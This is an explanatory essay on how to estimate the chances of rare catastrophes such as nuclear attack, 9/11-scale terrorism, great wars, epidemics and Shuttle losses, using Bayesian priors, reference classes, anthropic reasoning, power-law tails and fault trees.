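The estimated 1.2% annual chance of a nuclear attack should fall with each further year without one, because each such year is more evidence of a low rate. The chance of no attack is 82/83 in the first year, 83/84 in the second if the first passes without one, and so on up to 181/182 in the hundredth. When these fractions are multiplied, almost everything cancels and leaves 82/182, or 45%, so the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next century is about 55%. Holding the annual chance at 1.2% for the whole century would wrongly give 70%.

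The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, with density proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Unlike Laplace's flat prior, it gives the same answer whether we express the rate as a probability, as odds or in some other way, so it avoids the weakness that Keynes saw in the principle of indifference. It also puts more weight on extreme rates, with a 6.4% chance that the annual rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under the flat prior. After 81 quiet years its average rate is 0.5/82, or 0.6%, and the same multiplication (81.5/82, then 82.5/83, up to 180.5/181) gives a 33% chance of nuclear use in the next century.

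The two priors work like imaginary data. Laplace's adds one year with a nuclear attack and one year without to the real record, and Jeffreys' adds half a year of each. If there had been 20 attacks in 81 years, the two estimates would be nearly the same, at 25.3% and 25.0%. With no attacks, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, so Jeffreys' estimate is about half of Laplace's.

Both priors also start from an average rate of 50%, as though a nuclear attack in 1946 had been equally likely to happen or not. A forecaster who had instead started from 1%, as confidently as if they had seen one attack in a century, would now estimate 1/181, or about 0.55%. The right starting point depends on what the forecaster knows about wars, weapons and governments, and further statistics can't settle it.

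Forecasters must also choose when the record starts. If it starts in 1945, one of its 82 years had an attack, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%, about twice the earlier figure. One forecaster could leave 1945 out because no other country could have retaliated in kind at the time, while another could insist on including it because it is the only direct evidence that a government will use the bomb.

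### A rate that changes with time

All these calculations assume a constant rate. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% in every year since 1946, the chance of 81 years without it would be 44%. That chance would also be about 44% if the annual rate had been 2% until 1985 and zero since, or zero until 2006 and 4% since. The record therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these three histories. But if the latest rate in each continues, the chance of nuclear use in the next century is 63% in the first, zero in the second and 98% in the third.

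A record without the event limits only the average rate over the whole period. To say anything about the current rate, a forecaster also needs a view of how the danger has changed, for example because arsenals have shrunk or more countries have nuclear weapons. That view cannot come from the record, and a longer record may not help. Lo and Mueller make a similar point about a simulated share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days of August 2007. Because markets keep changing, a longer history of share prices would have done little to explain the loss.

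Risk can also concentrate in a few moments. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*). If one in three was right, that year carried about as much risk as 40 years at 1% a year. An average over 81 years would then be too high for most years and much too low for a crisis, when leaders most need a forecast.

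### Which past events count as similar

When an event has happened once or never, a forecaster can count similar events instead. But the event belongs to many reference classes, as does the man in Hájek's example who wants to live to 80. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report one reply to sceptics such as Keynes, which is that every event is unique in some way, and how unique it looks depends on how we define the class.

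The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters, holds that uniqueness is a matter of degree. One example in Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* is the standoff between Greece's new socialist government and its creditors, which led people to ask whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left the euro, but governments had defaulted on their debts and left other currency unions. A forecaster could therefore ask how often such things happen in similar situations, then adjust for what was special about Greece.

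There is some evidence that using comparison classes helps. Tetlock's research team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters in several techniques. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that using comparison classes correlated with accuracy, while some other parts of the training correlated with inaccuracy. This is only a correlation, and it comes from questions that were resolved soon enough to score. The same list of commandments includes avoiding "cloud-like" questions, on which even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance. A question about a catastrophe in the next century may well be one of those.

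The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried the method on an event with no precedent, human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across the board. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes of past events that AGI might resemble and calculated how often each ended in extinction or serious failure. Some of the results for a 50-year period were:

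| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Species that die out when a more intelligent one appears | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect, such as recalled cars | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

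No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior to estimate the risk from threatening inventions, and noted that the results depend heavily on that prior. The lowest estimate, 0.61%, is what the prior gives for 81 harmless cases, just as it does for 81 years without nuclear use. The highest, 6.33%, is what it gives for about seven harmless cases. The estimate therefore varies tenfold depending on which inventions are judged threatening enough to include and whether they are counted singly or in categories.

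Freitas-Groff's overall estimates of the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The range comes from different ways of interpreting and combining the reference classes, not just from which class a forecaster picks. A few high estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while tiny ones pull down the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root. For the species class, the arithmetic mean is 13 times the geometric mean of the same data.

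Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side proposes its favourite class and the disagreement remains. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or low estimate. People who compare AGI with the arrival of humans among other animals will worry more than those who compare it with asteroids. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to find out what people disagree about, but a government cannot decide how much to spend from a range whose top is more than 1,600 times its bottom.

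### The anthropic shadow

Extinction raises another difficulty, because nobody can look back on a past in which everyone died. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the record of the worst natural disasters misleadingly mild, so we underestimate how often they happen.

Their simplest example concerns a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Say the chance of one in a million years is $P = 0.5$, and the chance that humans survive it is $Q = 0.1$. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption and people are still alive. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study the past, only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. In general, Bayes' rule gives the chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past as

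$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Here it is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Survivors who took that as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that we cannot observe because no one would have survived it. They think it matters for hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, that we understand poorly, and whose frequency we know mainly from records on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares qualify to some extent. Evidence from beyond Earth weakens the effect. For example, astronomers can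 look for dangerous asteroids directly instead of counting craters.

Some physicists worried that a collision in a particle accelerator might set off a collapse of the vacuum, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing one. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to notice if it had happened. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids this problem by using the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. It concludes that natural causes produce such a catastrophe less than once in a billion years.

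### Is survival itself evidence?

Other writers think the shadow has almost no effect on the estimates. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that planets with survivors have fewer past catastrophes than the true rate implies, on average. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

We can check this with the imaginary planets. Suppose 1,000 are dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 are safer, with a 10% chance. On both kinds, an eruption kills everyone nine times in ten. The people on one planet have had no eruption and wonder which kind they live on. On the dangerous planets 550 populations survive, 500 of them without an eruption. On the safer planets 910 survive, 900 of them without one. If we look only at survivors, having had no eruption is weak evidence of safety, because it is true of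 91% of surviving populations on dangerous planets and 99% on safer ones. But survivors are also 1.65 times as common on the safer planets. Taking both facts into account, the odds that the people live on a safer planet are 900 to 500, or 1.8 to 1, the same as if eruptions never killed anyone.

So the dispute is about whether our own existence counts as evidence. In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), the EA Forum user tobycrisford tests this with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, pulls the trigger and survives. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Someone who thinks survival is not evidence, because they could never have observed their own death, should not mind switching guns for a second round. But keeping the same gun gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about 1 in 1,000.

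On this analysis, the shadow does return if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. But "the same point" is hard to define for aliens, and other choices make the effect disappear. Bostrom, who helped write the argument for the shadow, had said in an earlier book that conclusions of this kind deserve trust only if they do not depend much on which observers we count, and the post uses this principle against the argument. The critics seem to have the better case, since the argument for the shadow requires us to ignore evidence we would use in any other setting.

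The anthropic shadow has little effect on the nuclear record. Most people who study nuclear war expect that some people would survive one, so if a war had happened in 1983, someone would probably still be here to count it.

### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on the chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is $\mu$ a year, the chance of lasting $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. This is the same reasoning as the rule of three, with 200,000 years in place of 81.

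An extinction rate above 1 in 87,000 a year would give humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long, and a rate above 1 in 14,000 would give it less than a one in a million chance. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the 1 in 10 threshold falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

They also tested whether the shadow could bias the result, by modelling how long a species takes to develop the ability to study its own past. In their simplest model this happens by chance, at a constant rate. Even if it usually takes billions of years, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because the few survivors in a very dangerous world would have developed science unusually quickly and so would have a short past to study. If the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, typical observers would have a record of about 1,000 years, whereas ours covers 200,000.

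The limit fails only if developing science takes a nearly fixed, very long time, so that no species could do it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because signs of modern behavior, such as advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. They also compared their limits with evidence that depends less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a generous count gives only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One estimate puts large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, close to their most cautious limit, but the smaller eruptions in that category probably could not kill everyone. Thomas, for different reasons, also thinks the survival record needs no large correction, so the limit holds under either side's reasoning.

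The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it does not apply to nuclear weapons, human-caused climate change or other new technology. If Kennedy's lower figure for 1962 was right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit.

The limit still helps test estimates for a danger that is part old and part new. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they were for our ancestors, or at least 870 times if the limit based on the genus *Homo* is right. The limit can't be used this way for a weapon or machine that did not exist a century ago, because our ancestors never faced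 it.

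## Can small disasters show how often large ones will come?

A record that contains no great disaster may still contain hundreds of small ones, which flood engineers, insurers and seismologists use to estimate how often a much larger one should come. With 50 years of river levels, for example, an engineer can estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 500 years. This works only if the pattern among the small events also holds for events larger than any on record, and there are no data in the record to check whether it does.

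### Power laws and extreme value theory

For many kinds of disaster the pattern looks like a power law. Choose a threshold size $x_0$. Among events at least that large, the share that reach size $x$ or more is

$$P(X \ge x \mid X \ge x_0) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{a}$$

The number $a$ is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If it is 1.5, an event ten times larger is about 32 ($10^{1.5}$) times rarer. A country that has 32 floods a century that kill at least 100 people should then expect one a century that kills at least 1,000, and one about every 3,000 years that kills at least 10,000.

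Human heights roughly follow a bell curve, so no adult is ten times as tall as another. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans whose heights follow a power law with the same average as today. One of them would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 cm tall. Someone walking past these people in a line would see long runs of tiny ones, then a giant whose height changed the average so far.

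Statisticians estimate the exponent $a$ from $n$ events above the threshold $x_0$ by dividing $n$ by the sum of $\ln(x_i/x_0)$, where $x_i$ is the size of event $i$. Many researchers, including Clauset, instead publish $a+1$, the exponent of the probability density.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set, gives some reason to expect such patterns. In the 1970s mathematicians proved that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold $u$ roughly follow a single family of curves, called the generalized Pareto distribution:

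$$P(X-u > w \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. If $\xi$ is positive, the far tail is a power law with $a = 1/\xi$. If $\xi$ is zero, the tail is exponential, so each extra metre of flood water cuts the probability by the same factor. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a largest possible size. A statistician can therefore estimate the tail by fitting two numbers, without knowing what caused the events.

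The theorem applies as the threshold rises indefinitely, but a real record has too few events above a very high threshold to fit a curve. Lowering the threshold adds ordinary events, which may follow a different pattern. Most disputes about the method are about where to set the threshold.

### Asteroids, earthquakes and magnetic storms

Extrapolation is most trustworthy when the cause is physical and changes little. *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth* (Brown, Spalding and colleagues, 2002) used eight and a half years of satellite records of small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere, and found about $3.7E^{-0.9}$ impacts a year with an energy of at least $E$ kilotons of TNT. Extrapolating this formula gives an explosion of 10,000 kilotons or more, like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, about once in 1,000 years.

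Astronomers can test such a curve against a separate estimate, made by counting asteroids through telescopes. The two estimates don't fully agree. After an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 with an energy of about 500 kilotons, Brown and other researchers estimated that objects tens of metres across might strike ten times as often as other methods had suggested. Still, a factor of ten is a small error for this field, and more observations can reduce it.

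Earthquakes follow a power law too, and each extra unit of magnitude makes them about ten times rarer. If that pattern continued, the 6.3-year interval that California's 2014 model gave for magnitude 6.7 would imply an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more about every 126 years. That is a 21% chance within 30 years, three times the model's figure. Part of the gap probably arises because a larger earthquake needs a longer fault, so the power law cannot continue indefinitely. Seismologists often use a "tapered" version that falls off faster at the largest magnitudes.

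Knowing what causes a disaster does not make up for a short record of past ones. Magnetic storms, which the Sun sets off and which can damage power grids, are an example that USGS geophysicist Jeffrey Love discussed at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). Statistical models rate storms like those of 1859 and 1921 as 500-year events, yet two have occurred since 1859. This doesn't refute the models, because a 500-year storm had about a 28% chance of recurring in the 163 years from 1859 to 2022. But two such storms would be less surprising if the true average interval were 100 years.

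### Terrorist attacks as large as 9/11

The September 11 attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, nearly six times as many as the next deadliest terrorist attack in a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack of that size was likely, judging from the smaller ones.

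Their simplest calculation uses the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. The tail exponent was about 1.4, so the chance that any one of these attacks would kill at least 2,749 is $(10/2{,}749)^{1.4}$, or about 0.000385. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

$$1-(1-0.000385)^{994} \approx 32\%$$

This treats the exponent as known exactly. To allow for error in the exponent, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the record itself. They left out 9/11 so that it could not influence its own estimate. Then they drew attacks at random from the rest, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had a sample as large as the original. They fitted a tail to each of 10,000 such samples, calculated the chance of an attack as large as 9/11, and averaged the results.

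Clauset and Woodard also didn't know which kind of curve was right, so they tried a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential. The last two eventually fall faster than any power law, but can look much like one over the range of the data. Statistical tests could not separate them. The estimated chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 in those 40 years ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve. They concluded that the size of 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

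The range of 11% to 35% covers only the averages for each curve. The 90% intervals around those averages run from 6% to 67%. When Clauset and Woodard switched to the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, their power-law estimate rose to 53%. For attacks in rich countries alone, the estimate was 3% or 23%, depending on the threshold.

The journal published six comments with the study, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In the most damaging one, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the same attacks. With a threshold of 10 deaths, their estimate was close to Clauset and Woodard's lowest, but it fell sharply as they raised the threshold.

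| Analysis | Threshold (deaths) | Chance of an attack as large as 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard, power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Clauset and Woodard, power law | Chosen afresh for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Clauset and Woodard, stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Clauset and Woodard, log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Reich and Porter, generalized Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
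| Reich and Porter, generalized Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Reich and Porter, generalized Pareto | 100 | About 0 | 0–0.2% |

Reich and Porter compared the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States. Most rain there comes from thunderstorms, but the extremes come mostly from tropical storms, so thunderstorm records are a poor guide to the extremes. They doubted that more than 800 attacks were comparable to 9/11. Mohler (2013) made a similar point about bombings, the type of attack that Clauset and Woodard had found most likely to produce another 9/11. The power law fitted the 40 or 50 deadliest bombings badly, and when Mohler fitted a separate exponent to those, the estimate fell from 37% to about 4%.

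In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard pointed out that raising the threshold also shrinks the sample, and that flexible curves can then fit chance patterns in the data. Only 33 attacks other than 9/11 had killed more than 100 people. Clauset and Woodard preferred the power law because it is simple and because researchers had proposed mechanisms that would produce one, but they admitted that statisticians have no settled way to choose the threshold. Reich and Porter accepted that the power-law estimates change much less with the threshold than their own estimates do. On this evidence, nobody can say whether 9/11 was an outlier, because the answer depends on the choice of threshold, and there are too few data to settle that choice.

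The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data with known true values. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. It roughly did in four of their six set-ups, but in the other two it did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

### Assassinated presidents and changing rates

Other critics doubted that terrorism in 1968 and in 2007 belonged to one unchanging process. White (2013) gave the example of assassinations of American presidents. There were none before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 who relied on the record would have expected none in the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 using the previous 40 years would have expected about five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

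Part of this objection is that sparse counts mislead even when the rate is constant. That part applies less to Clauset and Woodard, who had 994 large attacks to work with. But the objection does apply to the number of future attacks, which they had to assume in order to forecast. For 2012 to 2021, they gave a 19% to 46% chance of another attack as large as 9/11 if there continued to be about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. With 400 a year the chance was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. Mohler noted that most of this spread came from uncertainty about the number of attacks, and little from the choice of curve for attack sizes. A model Mohler fitted to past attacks favoured the scenario with about 2,000 a year.

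Gill (2013) noted that home-grown terrorism in Western Europe had declined sharply, while Eastern Europe had almost none before the Soviet Union collapsed. Gill also questioned whether deaths measure the size of an attack. In May 2013, two men murdered a soldier in London a week after a series of attacks in Iraq killed 449 people, but most people in Western countries heard only about the soldier. Schoenberg (2013) thought a tapered power law, like the one seismologists use, might make 9/11 an outlier after all, and added that people's reactions to a terrorism forecast can make it come true or fail.

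Clauset and Woodard acknowledged that the process could not be strictly constant. Their estimate also reflects past prevention efforts, because the database contains only attacks that took place.

### The average size of a disaster beyond a threshold

So far the question has been how likely a disaster is to cross a threshold, such as 2,749 deaths. A government also needs to know how bad it is likely to be if it does. For a power law with exponent $a$, the average size of the events that reach a threshold $K$ is

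$$E[X \mid X \ge K] = \int_K^\infty x\,\frac{aK^a}{x^{a+1}}\,dx = aK^a\int_K^\infty x^{-a}\,dx = \frac{aK}{a-1}$$

The fraction in the first integral is the probability density for events above $K$. The last step works only if $a$ is greater than 1. At $a=1.5$ the average is $3K$, and at $a=1.1$ it is $11K$. At $a=1$ or below, the average is infinite. The average of the recorded events then never settles on a stable value, because sooner or later a new event is large enough to change it greatly.

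A small error in the exponent changes the average size of events far more than the probability of a large one. Suppose a researcher estimates an exponent of 1.1 when the true value is 1.01. The chance that an event above $K$ also exceeds $10K$ is then 9.8% rather than the estimated 7.9%, but the average size of events above $K$ is $101K$ rather than $11K$.

Errors much larger than this are normal. An exponent $a$ estimated from $n$ events has a standard error of about $a/\sqrt{n}$. With 50 events and a true exponent of 1.5, the standard error is 0.21, so 95% of estimates would fall between about 1.1 and 1.9. Those exponents imply averages from $13K$ down to $2K$. In 15% of Clauset and Woodard's samples, the exponent came out near 1.2 instead of 1.4, which would raise the average from 3.5 to 6 times the threshold. Forecasters can therefore be right about how often disasters exceed a given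 size and still be badly wrong about the harm. This point underlies Taleb's dispute with Tetlock over the value of forecasting.

### Wars

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at a constant average rate. In a study first published in 2018, Clauset tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.53. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing was consistent with a constant rate.

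If both patterns continue, there is a 43% chance in any century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had about 16.6 million. That is roughly one such war every 161 years.

Many historians and political scientists think the world has become more peaceful since 1945. Clauset counted the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars in the record, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, and only five in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether this was unusual, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each a size drawn at random from the record. In 62% of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long with as few large wars. By this test, the peace would have to last about another century to count as evidence that the rate of large wars had changed. Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years in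 Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*.

The test has little statistical power, so it cannot rule out a change. Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic, and admits he cannot explain why the statistics would have stayed constant while populations, weapons and the number of states changed so much. The record consists mostly of wars without nuclear weapons, so it is little help to a forecaster who believes that these weapons deter large wars or would make them far deadlier.

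Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer record of 565 conflicts since the first century, which included civil wars and counted civilian deaths. For conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated an exponent of about 0.67. Wars that killed at least five million people came about 93 years apart on average, with an average deviation of 114 years, so they did not consider several decades without one to be evidence of a decline.

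An exponent below 1 implies that the average war has an infinite number of deaths, which is impossible, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by setting an upper limit $H$, the world's population of 7.2 billion in 2015, and a lower limit $L$. They converted each death toll $Y$ into

$$Z = L - H\,\ln\!\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

This conversion barely changes the toll of any recorded war but stretches tolls near 7.2 billion towards infinity. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the converted figures, then converted back to get a finite average. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, that average was 37 million deaths. The recorded conflicts had a lower average, 18 million, because the record is too short to include the largest conflicts that the fitted distribution allows.

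The 37 million figure is more reasonable than infinity, but it still depends on the shape of the curve between the deadliest war so far and the end of humanity. It is better evidence that the recorded average is too low than of what the true average is.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues later found a possible cause for the pattern. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) studied yearly deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and modeled each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by a random factor. In civil wars, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold as to fall by the same proportion. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, while wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. A model built from these factors reproduced the sizes of both kinds of war, and versions without escalation produced too few large ones. This makes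 the power law more credible, but it also means the final toll of a particular war is hard to forecast, because deaths in a conflict that starts small can multiply many times over.

### Epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used records of epidemics since 1600. The intensity of an epidemic, measured as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, had a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer. But the number of epidemics a year varied ninefold over the period, so the annual chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. At the current rate, such epidemics come about 400 years apart on average. Marani and colleagues estimated that the annual chance of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades, as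 people come into more contact with animal diseases.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, applied the method from their study of wars to 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years. They again found a tail so heavy that the average looked infinite, and argued that governments should act early against a new disease without waiting for a reliable estimate of its toll. Álvaro Corral (2021) reanalysed their data and found them compatible with a power law, but lighter-tailed curves fitted equally well. Artificial data from one of these, the log-normal distribution, looked just like the real data. Terrorism data present the same difficulty, and death tolls from ancient and medieval plagues are much less certain than those from modern bombings.

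Corral's criticism undermines any precise figure for expected deaths, but the case for early action against a new disease still holds up fairly well, because the harm could be enormous under either curve.

### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, argues that some of the largest events do not fit the curve for smaller ones. He calls them dragon kings, "kings" because of their size and "dragons" because they have a distinct origin. If a large event is only a small one that did not stop, as Geller and colleagues argued for earthquakes, nothing distinguishes it at the start. A dragon king has an additional cause, such as feedback in which each failure triggers the next. If Sornette is right, extrapolating from small events would underestimate how often the largest occur, but the additional cause might give some warning.

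Sornette and others have reported dragon kings, the few worst cases that lie well above the curve that fits the rest, among stock market crashes and nuclear accidents. Forest fires suggest a plausible mechanism. If firefighters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up until a fire starts that they cannot control. Until then, the record would contain only small fires and make the forest look safe.

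A large gap between the largest event and the second largest is weak evidence that the largest had a special cause. In a power law with exponent $a$, the chance that the largest event is at least $r$ times the second largest is $r^{-a}$. The 9/11 attacks were about 5.5 times as deadly as the next attack. With an exponent of 1.4, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about 9% of records, and with Clauset's exponent of 0.53 for wars, in about 40%. So the heavier the tail, the harder it is to recognise a dragon king by its size. The model of Clauset, Walter and colleagues also counts against special causes for the largest wars, because in it the same process of escalation produces wars of every size.

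Whether 9/11 counts as a dragon king also depends on the threshold. It would qualify on Reich and Porter's analysis with a threshold of 100 deaths, but not on Clauset and Woodard's. Better evidence comes from the causes of the largest disasters. Engineers can trace how a reactor that loses its cooling overheats, melts its fuel and breaches the barriers that contain the radiation, and can show that this does not happen in a minor leak. Nobody has identified a comparable sequence that separates the largest terrorist attacks from the rest.

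## Can a model stand in for missing history?

Engineers can estimate how often a system is likely to fail from the failure records of its parts, even if nobody has seen the whole system fail. A new type of reactor has no history of accidents, but its pumps and valves resemble thousands already in service. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, engineers use it to work out what can go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be.

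### Building a probability from parts

A fault tree starts with the failure that engineers want to avoid and works back to its causes, which are joined by gates. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, so two independent causes with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ produce the failure with probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. At an AND gate both must happen, so the probability is $p_1p_2$. An event tree works forward from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system that might then work or fail.

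Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps. Either can cool the core alone, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. An AND gate combines the two failures, so both pumps should fail once in a million attempts. If the main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the core should overheat once in a billion years.

Suppose that one pump failure in ten happens because a flood fills the room where both pumps stand. Both pumps fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, and the core overheats once in 10 million years, or 100 times as often. If the engineers assumed that pumps fail independently, a third pump in the same room would cut the calculated risk a thousandfold, but it would hardly change the real risk. The real risk is higher still if the earthquake that breaks the pipe can also cut the power to the pumps.

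Engineers can add a flood to a fault tree if they think of it. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (De Persis, Bosque and colleagues, 2019) uses a more flexible diagram, in which one event can lead to several others, to estimate the chance that a spacecraft explodes during a controlled return through the atmosphere. Little data was available, so the method relies on engineers, who give a range for the likelihood of the cause they know best and then rate the other causes as more or less likely than that one. In an illustration with four basic causes, the chance of failure came out at 8.8%, or 9.7% when the expert made fewer comparisons. Some of the numbers that go into a fault tree may therefore be opinions, even if the result looks precise.

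### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before the Challenger accident, managers put the chance of a loss at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

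The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The record rules out the managers' estimate, but it fits any constant rate between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19, so it can't show that the engineers' figure was accurate.

A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature solid-fuel rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the count covered unmanned rockets, and wrote that a manned vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials had a point that unmanned rockets were an imperfect comparison, but they offered no better one.

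The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines were just as far apart. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights before the Challenger disaster. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Engineers had fitted a formula to the erosion data, but the measured erosion ranged from about half to twice what it predicted. The failure of a seal in one of Challenger's boosters destroyed the vehicle.

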